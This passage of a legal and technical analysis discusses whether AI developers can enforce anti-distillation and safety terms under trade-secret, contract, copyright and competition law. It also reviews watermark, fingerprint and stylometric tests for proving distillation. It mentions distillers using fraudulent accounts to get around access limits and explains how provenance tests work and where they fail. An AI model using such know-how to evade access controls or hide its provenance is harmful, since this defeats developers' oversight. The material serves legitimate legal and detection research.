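A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The weights of a model that A keeps on its own servers easily qualify. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main US federal statute, taking them by hacking would be misappropriation. The Act also allows reverse engineering, which means buying a product and working out how it was made. A distiller who pays for T and studies its answers seems to be reverse engineering it.

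Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, knows of no published decision on distillation and considers *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) a useful guide. Compulife ran a public website that gave life-insurance quotes, and competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many by machine could be an improper way to acquire the database behind them. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a newsletter article for software developers, reports that the courts later found the competitors liable and that an appeal court upheld the result in 2024.

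Distillers also automate their queries. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. One person could manage the average of about 670 exchanges per account, so a court would have to consider the accounts together to see that the volume was beyond human capacity. Legal Layer concedes that the comparison has a bigger weakness. Compulife's competitors were copying a database record by record, whereas a student model estimates how its teacher behaves. Learning how a product works by watching what it does can fairly be called reverse engineering.

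Legal Layer nevertheless argues that anyone who knowingly breaks an anti-distillation term loses the defence, because the law protects people who study a product they hold without restrictions. Courts have enforced contracts that forbid reverse engineering. The objection is that Congress deliberately left reverse engineering lawful, and a company should not be able to turn it into theft by adding a line to its terms of use. On that view, A has only its contract claim. Tishler considers the question open.

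The Act's wording suggests that a breach alone is not enough. Its list of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. A term that forbids training a competing model is not a duty to keep anything secret, and most developers let customers publish what the model writes. Opening an account under a false identity, however, is misrepresentation in the ordinary sense. A therefore has a plausible trade-secret claim against a distiller who lied to get access, but a much weaker one against a customer who used its own name and broke the terms. In the EU, the Trade Secrets Directive also permits reverse engineering but lets a contract remove that permission, according to Legal Layer, so a breach should carry more weight there.

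Trade-secret law can bind someone who promised nothing. The Act covers a person who uses a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came through someone who used improper means to get it or who owed the owner a duty to limit its use. In *Pioneer v. Holden*, a seed company won a trade-secret case over corn that a rival had bred from its secret line. If C downloaded S1 in good faith, A could write to C explaining where the model came from, making it harder for C to plead ignorance about anything it did afterwards. Tishler doubts that rules written for secrets passing between identifiable people and companies fit a model that anyone can download from Hugging Face.

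Trade-secret claims fit authorised distillation even worse. If A lets B distil T and publish S1, nobody has used improper means and S1 is no longer a secret. A would have a claim only if B and C kept S1 confidential under contracts that limited its use. A could then pursue a company that received S1 from B and had reason to know of the limits. So trade-secret law would help A most within small confidential groups and against distillers that A never authorised, who are the least likely to accept safety terms.

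D's position depends on how it got its data. A public dataset of answers, which its collectors obtained from their own accounts, contains nothing secret, and D has done nothing improper by downloading it. Legal Layer says it would be very difficult to prove that D had reason to know otherwise, particularly after someone had cleaned and repackaged the data. If D paid a customer of A to collect the answers, A could add a claim for interference with contract, which covers outsiders who knowingly persuade someone to break a contract. Thomson Reuters also made this claim against Ross. Because it is a state-law claim, federal copyright law might override it.

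### Restrictions attached to goods

A servitude is a legal restriction that stays with property when it changes hands. Servitudes on land are common. A landowner can promise a neighbour never to build above two storeys, and the promise can bind later owners because buyers can check the public records before they buy. If the law allowed the same for goods, A could attach a ban on weapons work to S1 and enforce it against every owner without a patent, a copyright or a chain of contracts.

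American courts have mostly refused to let sellers restrict what later buyers do with goods when those buyers never agreed to the terms. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher had printed a notice in a novel that selling it for less than a dollar would infringe the copyright. Macy's knew about the notice and sold the novel for 89 cents. The Supreme Court held that copyright did not let the publisher set the price of later sales by people with whom it had no contract. The judges in *Lexmark* drew on the same tradition, which goes back to a seventeenth-century English view that someone who sells a thing outright should not keep control of it.

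Molly Shaffer Van Houweling, a law professor at Berkeley, examined the reasons for this hostility in *The New Servitudes* (2008), which compared the licences that travel with software and other copyrighted works to older restrictions on land and goods. One reason is that if any object might have terms attached, every buyer has to check for them, even when there are none. Restrictions also outlast the circumstances that justified them, and a later owner may be unable to find the person who could release them. And they can harm people outside the deal, for example by keeping goods away from competitors or limiting what people can say about a product.

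The last of these objections is weakest for safety terms, because a ban on weapons work is meant to protect outsiders, whereas a ban on training competing models mostly protects A. The other two objections apply to both kinds of ban. C would have to trace S1 back through every teacher, merge and dataset to learn what it was allowed to do with the model. In ten years, A may have closed, and a rule written for today's models may make no sense. A public register of models and their restrictions would make checking easier, as land records do, and an expiry date or a public body with the power to lift the terms would deal with outdated ones. Courts could not easily set up such a system, so it would need legislation.

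A would currently have little to use against C. An English decision, *De Mattos v. Gibson* (1858), suggested that if someone acquires property knowing of an earlier contract about its use, a court could stop them from using it in a way that breaks the contract. Later judges have read the decision narrowly, and it applies only if C knew of the contract, so it would not help with a copy that had lost its licence. D is even harder to reach because it has only a file of sentences, which A probably does not own. Henderson and Lemley compare a claim over such sentences to a dictionary publisher telling readers how they may use the words they looked up.

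## When courts decline to enforce a use restriction

Suppose B accepted A's terms and then broke one, either by training a competing model on T's answers or by letting a customer use S1 for weapons work. A sues for breach of contract, and B admits that it broke its promise. B can still argue that a court should not enforce the promise. Its best argument comes from copyright law, even though A probably has no copyright in its model or the model's answers.

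In the United States, state law governs contracts and federal law governs copyright. Federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, a rule known as preemption. Copyright preemption takes two forms.

Express preemption comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act, which displaces any state-law right "equivalent" to a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to copy or adapt a work. A court first asks whether the material is of a kind that copyright covers. If it is, the court asks whether the state claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. If B promised not to republish T's answers, A would have to prove the promise and the copying. If the promise was instead not to use the answers to impersonate a real person, A would also have to prove the impersonation, which has nothing to do with copyright. American courts disagree about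 whether the promise itself counts as an extra element.

A might try to avoid preemption at the first step by arguing that a machine wrote the answers. If text without a human author is outside the subject matter of copyright, section 301 does not preempt a contract about it. Henderson and Lemley know of no case that decides the point, but they expect the argument to fail. Facts have no human author either, and section 301 still applies to facts in a written work.

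Under conflict preemption, a court considers whether enforcing the contract would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act. Congress left some material free for anyone to use and allowed fair use of the rest. A contract that took those freedoms from enough people could obstruct that policy.

### Two decisions that enforced the promise

ProCD collected the listings from more than 3,000 telephone directories and sold them on disc. The consumer version came with a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and offered the listings online for less. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, assumed that nobody owned a copyright in the listings and enforced the licence anyway. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that the licence was not equivalent to a copyright, because a copyright binds everyone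 while a contract binds only its parties. A stranger who found the disc in the street would not have been subject to the licence.

*Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) applied similar reasoning to a ban on reverse engineering. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for design software under a licence that forbade customers to reverse engineer it. Baystate, a rival, did so and released a competing product. The Federal Circuit enforced the licence, although reverse engineering a program can be fair use. Judge Dyk dissented on this point, accepting that companies could give up fair use in a freely negotiated contract but not that a seller could abolish it by putting the same terms in every package. The Fifth Circuit had refused to uphold a similar ban in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), but the *Bowers* majority distinguished that case because it concerned a Louisiana statute that made such licences enforceable, rather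 than a private agreement.

Both decisions would help A against B. Easterbrook's reasoning gives A less support further down the chain, because it depends on people outside the contract not being bound by it. The more people a flow-down clause binds, the more A's terms resemble a copyright.

### Two decisions that refused

Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of taking the transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Google said it had paid the people who did, so Genius sued for breach of its terms of service. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control copying and derivative use, which the Copyright Act reserves to copyright owners. Henderson and Lemley consider the facts almost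 identical to those of distillation, where a developer that does not own its model's answers uses standard terms to decide who may copy them and build on them.

The other case concerned Bright Data, which collects and sells public posts from the social network X. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that X's terms bound Bright Data, which had known about them and kept scraping. X still lost the case, and its claim about unauthorised access failed because it had not alleged any damage from the visits themselves, such as impaired servers.

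X's claim about copying failed because of conflict preemption. Henderson and Lemley explain that Judge William Alsup gave three reasons. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so it had no right to exclude others from using them. X's terms forbade scraping even when the scraping was fair use. The terms also restricted material that Congress had left free, such as user names and likes. Alsup wrote that enforcing the terms would let X "entrench its own private copyright system".

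In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, Rub, a law professor at Ohio State University, welcomed the change of question. Rub thinks it matters far more whether a contract undermines copyright's purposes than whether it resembles copyright. But Rub doubted that the opinion would settle the issue. Alsup came close to treating fair use as a right, when it is normally a defence. Appeal judges in the Ninth Circuit have mostly followed *ProCD* on express preemption. LinkedIn eventually won *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, which judges often cite in favour of scrapers, by enforcing its user agreement. Other judges also need not follow Alsup's opinion, because it came from a trial court.

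### Reddit v. Anthropic

In the main test since then, Reddit sued the AI developer Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots breached Reddit's user agreement by scraping users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court. It called the suit a "quintessential" copyright claim that Reddit had pleaded as contract and tort because it did not own the posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025).

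In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) summarises her reasoning. The posts were the kind of work that copyright covers, but the user agreement restricted methods of access and protected the site's infrastructure, which copyright does not do. Reddit's other four claims survived for related reasons. Reddit alleged, for instance, that Anthropic had bypassed privacy protections for users, and had ignored robots.txt, a file listing pages that bots should leave alone, while publicly claiming to obey it.

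This supports A less strongly than it appears to. The order settled only which court would hear the case, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. Any doubt about federal jurisdiction counted against Anthropic, and Thompson's statement that the user agreement bound Anthropic rests on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer.

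Anthropic raised preemption again in the state court in June, arguing that the rights Reddit was enforcing were both equivalent to copyright and in conflict with it (MLex, *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues*, 2026). At a hearing in August, the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how the ruling would go (Miller, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, 2026).

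Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and SerpApi, which sells scraping tools, in New York over Reddit posts taken from Google's search results. The judge dismissed Reddit's claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment as preempted, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). Neither claim was for breach of contract. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that Reddit may still pursue its claims that the two companies bypassed technical barriers against bots.

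A could follow Reddit and write terms about access, such as a ban on false names or on evading query limits. It would also have to show harm from the access. X failed to do this at first, but it later alleged server failures and slow service, and in November 2024 the court let its amended trespass claim proceed. Access terms have a bigger limitation for safety because they govern only how B obtained T's answers. B could comply with all of them and still sell S1 for weapons work.

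### Competing and doing harm

Henderson and Lemley expect courts to treat a ban on building competitors very differently from a responsible-use term, such as a ban on disinformation.

They think the ban on competitors is the most likely to fail because it is the closest to a private copyright, controlling who may copy the answers and make new products from them. All of Judge Alsup's objections to X's terms also apply to it. It gives the developer control over text it does not own, takes back rights that many developers have told customers they have in the output, and removes a fair use defence.

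A responsible-use term usually restricts something other than copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that runs a disinformation campaign by pasting social media posts into ChatGPT and posting the replies. OpenAI does not own the text, and the campaign copies and displays it, which favours preemption. But OpenAI would also have to prove why the group displayed the text. They compare this to a case in which the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers in its advertising. The surfers' claim survived preemption because Abercrombie had gone well beyond republishing the photograph by using their names and selling shirts like theirs.

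Some terms that look like responsible-use rules are really about copying. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users that it would recover any money it lost because they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property. Henderson and Lemley think such a claim would closely resemble those that failed in *ML Genius* and *Bright Data*. Vague terms will also face more scrutiny, and a blanket ban on medical diagnosis may itself do harm. If Alsup's approach spreads, even a good responsible-use term could be challenged, because it still gives a company control over material it does not own. Henderson and Lemley think such terms should survive, as Alsup said state privacy laws should.

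Who the developer sues may matter too. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for reports critical of the platform. As Rub recounts, the court held that X's loss of advertisers was not foreseeable when the parties agreed to the terms in 2019, and that the suit was in substance a defamation claim, which the First Amendment barred. A developer that invoked a safety term against researchers who had published embarrassing test results could expect a similar response.

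### A distillation ban with a safety reason

A can plausibly say it forbids distillation for safety, since distilled models often lose the original model's safeguards. Three possible clauses show how much that reason would help.

The first clause forbids B from training a model that competes with A. Safety is a poor explanation for this restriction, since a dangerous model doesn't have to compete with A.

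The second clause forbids B to train any model on T's answers, citing the loss of safeguards. In the Second Circuit that reason would probably make no difference, because B would break the clause by copying the answers and building on them, and courts have held that adding an element such as intent changes a claim's scope but not its nature. The reason would matter more in conflict preemption, where, as Rub explains, a judge compares the interests behind the state-law claim with those behind copyright. X hurt its own case by selling the data it forbade others to scrape, which suggested that it mainly wanted to be paid. A would weaken its case in the same way if it let any customer distil T for a higher fee, with no safety conditions.

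The third clause lets B train any model, including a competing one, but B separately promises to test the model before release and to keep it out of weapons work. Copying never breaches this contract. A has to prove that B skipped the test or put the model to a forbidden use, so the claim has a real extra element beyond copying.

Making permission to train conditional on testing suits a copyright owner, but A has no copyright and is better off with a promise from B to test the model. If testing is a condition and B fails to do it, the training itself becomes the breach, and A's claim again looks like one about copying.

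### Competition law and unfair terms

A company is generally free to refuse to deal with another. Dealing on condition that the other company does not compete is riskier, because American courts are more suspicious of conditions than of simple refusals. The antitrust claims about access brought by hiQ, which scraped LinkedIn profiles, failed. But in *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a court refused to dismiss a complaint alleging that LinkedIn gave better data access to companies that signed non-compete agreements. Courts commonly hold that agreements between rivals not to compete violate antitrust law. California has a statute against non-compete agreements, but its Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that a restraint between businesses is lawful if it is reasonable.

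If A had a copyright and sued B for infringing it, B could raise copyright misuse as a defence. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a program because its licence forbade customers to develop rival software for 99 years.

These rules pose little threat to a ban on weapons work, because such a ban keeps nobody out of A's market. Developers would need more care if they agreed on a standard list of safety terms, because that would be an agreement among competitors. A list that covered only harmful uses would be much easier to defend than one that also covered distillation.

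American courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, usually one in which both the bargaining and the terms were badly unfair. A company that signed with a lawyer's help would rarely succeed with this defence.

European law may be more favorable to A on the main question. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site took flight data from Ryanair's website, where users had to tick a box accepting terms that forbade this. EU law gives lawful users of a protected database some freedoms that a contract cannot remove. The EU's Court of Justice held that these freedoms do not apply to a database that the law does not protect, so Ryanair could restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. This is close to the result in *ProCD*. A's lack of a property right could therefore help its contract claim in Europe, whereas X's lack of one hurt its claim in California.

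EU competition law makes agreements between companies void if they restrict competition without enough benefit in return, and it forbids dominant companies from imposing unfair trading conditions. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms protects only consumers, so it would not help B. Under the Data Act, however, which has applied since September 2025, a term about data access or use that one company imposes on another does not bind the second company if the term grossly departs from good commercial practice. The company that supplied the term must prove that it did not impose the term unilaterally. B could argue that T's answers are data and that a ban on distillation is unfair in this way, though it would have trouble arguing the same about a ban on weapons work.

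### The labs' own training

Developers defend training on other people's text as fair use while forbidding others to train on theirs. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in this and think judges may be more willing to find that copyright law preempts the contract when such a company sues. In Reddit's case against Anthropic, a ruling that copyright law overrides Reddit's terms would help Anthropic's defence, but distillers could cite it against Anthropic's own ban on training competing models. The opposite ruling would make Anthropic's ban look stronger, along with the terms of every website that forbids scraping. Henderson and Lemley suspect that companies that depend on scraping would gain more from preemption than they would lose, which may be one reason developers have not sued over their terms.

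A developer could reply that it trained on public text, while its own answers come from a service that customers agreed to use on certain terms. But Reddit makes a similar argument about its user agreement. The charge of hypocrisy is much weaker against a ban on disinformation, because the developer is not denying others a freedom that it used to build its own model.

### Signed agreements

A's best response to these problems is to negotiate its terms. Alsup said that X's case did not involve an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". He objected to a "massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning standard terms that users must take or leave, which could change the rights of hundreds of millions of people. Rub thinks X would have had a significantly stronger case against preemption with a negotiated agreement, even if X only wanted to profit from the data, because the state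 would then have an interest in letting people make their own bargains. Dyk made the same distinction between negotiated and standard terms in *Bowers* two decades earlier.

McCabe wants courts to look harder at any contract that gives one company exclusive control over what an AI system has learned. A distillation agreement that made A the owner of S1 would invite that scrutiny, but one that left S1 with B and required B to test it would be much less likely to face it.

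Negotiation protects only the first contract in the chain. C probably clicked to accept B's standard licence, as thousands of others did, so its terms look more like X's. B should therefore pass on mainly the terms that a court could enforce in a standard licence, such as specific bans on harmful uses, and should require C to sign an agreement before taking on heavier duties.

The table ranks clauses from most to least likely to be enforceable against a company that accepted them. The order is a judgement about how an American court would rule, based on cases about other products.

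| Clause | Signed agreement | Standard terms | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test S1, report to A, allow audits or pay | Very likely | Likely | Copyright owners have no such rights, and even strict courts have enforced promises to pay |
| Specific ban on a harmful use, such as weapons work | Very likely | Likely | A must prove the harmful use as well as any copying |
| Duty to withdraw S1 after a defined safety failure | Likely | Uncertain | It stops copying, but only after A proves the failure |
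| Ban on false accounts or evading query limits | Likely | Likely if A can show damage | It concerns access, as in Reddit's case |
| Non-commercial use only | Likely | Depends on the court | *ProCD* enforced one; the Second Circuit might not |
| Rules on naming or labelling S1 when distributing it | Likely | Depends on the court | They regulate distribution, which copyright also covers |
| Ban on all distillation, for safety | Uncertain | Unlikely in the Second Circuit, uncertain elsewhere | It forbids copying and building on answers, whatever the reason |
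| Ban on building competitors | Uncertain | Least likely | It has the same problem, and competition law also applies |

Labelling rules rank low, which is a problem for A. A rule that S1 must carry T's name closely resembles the attribution condition that Jacobsen enforced for his model-train software, and Jacobsen succeeded because he owned a copyright. If A doesn't own one, B can use the resemblance to argue that copyright law preempts the rule. A duty to report S1 privately to A has no counterpart in copyright, so A should ask for both the label and the report.

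## Proving that one model was distilled from another

A can't enforce any clause about distilled models unless it can prove that a particular model was distilled from T. If B distils S1 from T and then claims to have trained it on its own data, S1's weights won't obviously show that the claim is false. A ban on distillation, a duty to label the student and a right to have it withdrawn are of little use to A if it can't disprove B's claim.

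What A has to prove depends on the contract. Meta's rule about Llama requires proof only that the developer trained on Llama's outputs. Google's purpose test also requires proof of what the developer intended, which no technical test can supply. A must also prove that B, the company it is suing, broke its own promise. That may depend on whether B collected T's answers through its own API account or downloaded somebody else's collection.

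In an American civil court, A only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, a standard called "preponderance of the evidence".

### Logs and self-descriptions

A's most direct evidence is its server logs, which show which account sent which prompts, when, and how much text it received. If an account in B's name requested thousands of worked maths solutions shortly before B released a maths model, A has reason to suspect distillation. But the logs show only that B collected the answers, and B can say that it was evaluating T or using it to tutor students. The account may also be in a false name, like those Anthropic reported, and A then needs other evidence to link it to B. If T's weights are downloadable, A has no logs.

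People often ask a suspected model who made it, but its answer is poor evidence of distillation. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models that misidentified their origin mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A model that names another company as its developer sometimes did learn from that company's models. One of the models that named OpenAI came from the Allen Institute for AI, and Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* that the institute's OLMo 2 learned from GPT-4o's answers. But public web text now contains a great deal of model output, including conversations in which a chatbot gives its name, so a model can pick up the same habit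 without distillation. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) attributes a related confusion, in which a model offers another company's links or documentation, to general training data that mentions popular services.

### Marks planted in the teacher's answers

A can prepare for a dispute by planting a fingerprint in T, a pattern that no other model has, hidden in T's answers on one subject. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested such a fingerprint in a teacher's answers on school maths. Each student trained on 1,000 examples. When 50 of those were maths examples, the fingerprint appeared on 57 of 100 maths test questions, well above the 22 that the method requires for a positive finding. With 100 maths examples, it appeared on 78. A student trained without maths examples never showed the fingerprint, and none of the students showed it on general questions. Like the Cre DNA in DuPont's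 mice, a planted fingerprint is an inherited marker that a laboratory can look for.

A watermark appears in nearly everything T writes. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A model often has two equally good next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally a random number determines the choice. In a watermarked model, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices in a long passage match it. Code and factual statements carry less of the watermark because they leave fewer choices. Anthropic and several other large developers adopted watermarks to comply with the EU AI Act, so this evidence will exist even for developers that never planned to sue a distiller.

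*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the watermark. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) presents the strongest published test for that trace. The test needs only text from the suspect model, but whoever runs it must have the teacher model and its secret key, so the tester must be A or an expert A trusts.

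The examiner picks a subject and puts 1,900 questions on it to the suspect, which yields about a million tokens. The teacher then answers separate questions on the same subject, once under its real key and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used with customers. For each set of answers, the examiner calculates how the weights of a small fixed model would shift if it trained on them. This turns a pile of text into a direction. Because all maths answers push the small model in similar ways, the examiner subtracts the directions that unrelated models share. The last step ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's:

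p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

If the suspect model never learned from T's watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking with the 999 decoys, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. If nine decoys match at least as well as the real key, the p-value is 1%.

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students for each of three versions of the watermark. The students started from 24 models with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters and learned from the maths solutions of a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

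| Preceding tokens the watermark uses | Students detected at 1% false alarms | Students detected at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 79% |
| 2 | 78% | 66% |
| 3 | 65% | 45% |

Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the maths. Neither compression that left a student usable nor further training by reinforcement learning made much difference. But when the examiners tested 100 of the maths students with programming questions, the method flagged no more than 5% of them at the 1% setting, so a clean result on one subject doesn't clear a model. Chang and colleagues also found that a test with access to the weights could still detect the trace in some students whose text no longer showed it, which gives A a reason to want an inspection right.

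The false-alarm rates in the table are theoretical. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) also tested whether a watermark passes to a student, and its test wrongly flagged students distilled from an unmarked copy of the teacher slightly more often than the intended 1%. An expert witness for A should measure the rate on students like these.

Even a perfect watermark test would not by itself prove A's contract claim. It shows that S1 trained on T's text, but Anthropic says its watermark holds no information about the customer. D's model, trained on a public dataset of T's answers, would also test positive, although D has promised nothing. A needs the watermark to connect S1 to T, and logs or B's own records to connect the text to B's account. The test also covers only direct students, so it is unclear whether the trace would be detectable in S2.

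### Comparing models that carry no mark

T's older answers have no watermark. Jang and colleagues designed a test for that situation. It needs only the answers that the suspect and a list of possible teachers give to the same questions. The method replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the dog sleeps" becomes article, noun, verb, and counts sequences of three to five tags. It averages each possible teacher's counts into a profile of its usual sentence patterns. It then drops the patterns that all the teachers use about equally and measures how far the suspect is from each profile. Because some profiles are close to all the models, it compares each distance with how far the other teachers usually are from that profile. If one teacher is clearly closer than the rest, the test identifies it as the suspect's teacher. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

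The researchers tested the method on twelve public models descended from DeepSeek's R1, most of which other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. On each of four question sets, it identified R1 as the source of all twelve and correctly did not attribute to R1 the two base models from which the family was built. The researchers also trained two groups of 19 student models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters each. The method identified the teacher of 18 students in the maths group and 15 in the conversation group. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the method never named a wrong one.

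The method often can't tell apart close relatives on the list of possible teachers, such as successive versions of a model or a teacher and its student. It might show that S2 belongs to T's family without showing whether C used T or S1. Jang and colleagues warn against treating such a result as conclusive evidence of a model's history. They add that a negative result doesn't show that the developer trained without the teacher's answers.

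*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tests for distillation more directly, by comparing the suspect model with a copy from before the suspected distillation and checking which teacher's text has become more probable. A related model can replace the exact copy, though the method is more reliable when the two are reasonably similar. Jang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their twelve R1 descendants, using maths questions. It identified all twelve with the right earlier copy, but only three with a copy that had already learned from R1. B is more likely than A to be able to run the test well, because B probably has the right copy and A probably doesn't.

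Other provenance tests look for fine-tuning, where the new model starts from the old one's weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares two models' weights to determine whether they began from separate random starting points. Its test found every related pair among 210 pairs of open models. But if B distilled T into S1 after starting S1 from scratch, S1 and T would be independent in this sense, so the test could clear S1 even though B was in plain breach.

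*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' text output. It gives a suspect model and its possible parents the same 3,000 random prompts and counts how often the suspect and each candidate choose the same next token. It identifies a candidate as the parent only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect does with any unrelated model in a control group. Across more than 600 models from Hugging Face with up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of the links it reported were right, and it found 80 to 90% of the real ones. All the links came from fine-tuning and similar adaptations. If B built a student on Alibaba's weights and trained it on T's answers, the test might well identify Alibaba's model as the parent.

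| Test | What the examiner needs | Does it find a student with separate weights? | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | The suspect's text, the teacher and its secret key | Yes, if the teacher's answers carried a watermark | 65 to 86% detected at 1% false alarms |
| Jang and colleagues | Text from the suspect and possible teachers | Yes | 33 of 38 teachers identified, no wrong ones named |
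| *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* | The suspect's probabilities and a copy from before distillation, or a similar model | Yes | 12 of 12 with the right copy, 3 of 12 with the wrong one, in Jang and colleagues' trial |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Text from the suspect, possible parents and unrelated models | Tested only on models adapted from a parent | 90 to 95% of reported links right |
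| *Independence Tests for Language Models* | Both models' weights | No | Every related pair found among 210 |

None of these studies measured accuracy on models whose developers had hidden the teacher, a weakness that a defence lawyer would raise. Researchers need to know the right answer to measure errors, so they test on student models they trained themselves or ones whose developers named the teacher. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026), for example, checked its method on six models whose published descriptions name the teacher.

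Models built separately can also resemble each other. Nikolić and colleagues point out that two medical models may answer alike because they share a subject. When they increased the number of prompts, their test found more of the true parents but also produced more false positives, because it began to detect real similarities that had nothing to do with descent. A single matching answer is even weaker evidence. In *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026), a score based on one example ranked a distilled model above an independent one only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

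### Why a flag can be wrong half the time

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tested its method on 100 student models with a fingerprint and 100 without, and noted that the split would not be so even in the real world. The split greatly affects how likely a positive result is to be correct.

Suppose A has a test that detects 90% of T's students and wrongly flags 1% of other models. A scans 5,000 public models, of which 50 are students of T. On average, the test flags 45 of the students and 49.5 of the other 4,950 models. The chance that a flagged model is a student of T is therefore 45 / 94.5, or about 48%.

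The general formula, with π for the share of students among the models tested, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, is:

P(student, given a flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Now suppose A tests only companies it already had some reason to suspect, such as heavy users of its API that released a similar model soon afterwards, and that 5% of these distilled T. A positive result from the same test is then correct about 83% of the time (0.045 / 0.0545).

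| Situation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of 5,000 models, 1% of them students | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| Suspects only, 5% of them students | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| Scan of 5,000 models, 1% of them students | 45% | 0.1% | 82% |

In the scan, a flag without other evidence falls just short of the civil standard. Among the suspects, a flag meets the standard easily, although about one accusation in six would still be wrong. A flag from this test makes distillation more likely than not if the prior probability is above about 1.1%, or one model in 91. A's logs are therefore more useful than they seem, because even a weak reason to suspect B can be enough for a positive test to raise the probability of distillation above 50%.

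The last row uses the strict setting from Chang and colleagues' hardest case. It would miss more than half of the students but produce only about five false alarms. A developer that wants to sue should choose the strict setting, while one that wants to warn every user of a dangerous flaw in T should choose the loose one, because an unnecessary warning does much less harm than a false accusation.

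Small trials leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. Jang and colleagues had no false accusations among 38 student models, but a test that wrongly accuses 5% of models would still make no errors on 38 about one time in seven. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a scan of 5,000 unrelated models would produce about 250 false alarms. The accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues report also depends on how many of the tested models descend from another, which was 383 of the 531 in their larger collection. If only one in 100 did, a much smaller share of the reported links would be correct.

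A second test helps if it can fail for different reasons than the first. If two independent tests with these error rates were both positive, the 48% would rise to about 99%. A second test would add much less if both measured writing style, since text that the two developers took from the same website could fool both tests.

### Pioneer's corn

American courts have already decided a similar case about corn, *Pioneer Hi-bred International v. Holden Foundation Seeds* (Eighth Circuit, 1994). Seed companies make hybrid corn by crossing two inbred lines, which breeders have self-pollinated until the plants are nearly uniform. Pioneer's best-selling hybrid had a secret parent called H3H. Pioneer protected the secret by having its growers sign confidentiality contracts, leaving its fields unlabeled, and marking its seed bags with codes.

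Holden developed inbred lines and sold them to about 200 other seed companies, which used them to compete with Pioneer. Its most popular lines in the 1980s included LH38, LH39 and LH40. Pioneer sued, claiming that Holden had bred them from H3H or from a nearly identical Pioneer line. Holden answered that they came from its own line, L120.

Nobody could test L120 because Holden had thrown the seed away two years before the lawsuit, when it computerized its inventory and cleared out old lines. Holden also had no proper record of how it had bred L120, although breeders commonly recorded this in nursery books and Holden's own books had been meticulous in the late 1960s. At Pioneer's request, the judge made Holden commit to one account of the breeding before the scientific evidence came in, so that it could not adjust its account to fit that evidence.

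According to that account, Holden had crossed a disease-resistant corn with a public line called Oh43, then repeatedly crossed the offspring with Oh43. The resistant corn's share was one half after the first cross and halved with each later one. After five later crosses it would be 1.6%, so L120 should have been more than 98% Oh43. The experts could therefore use Oh43 in place of the missing seed.

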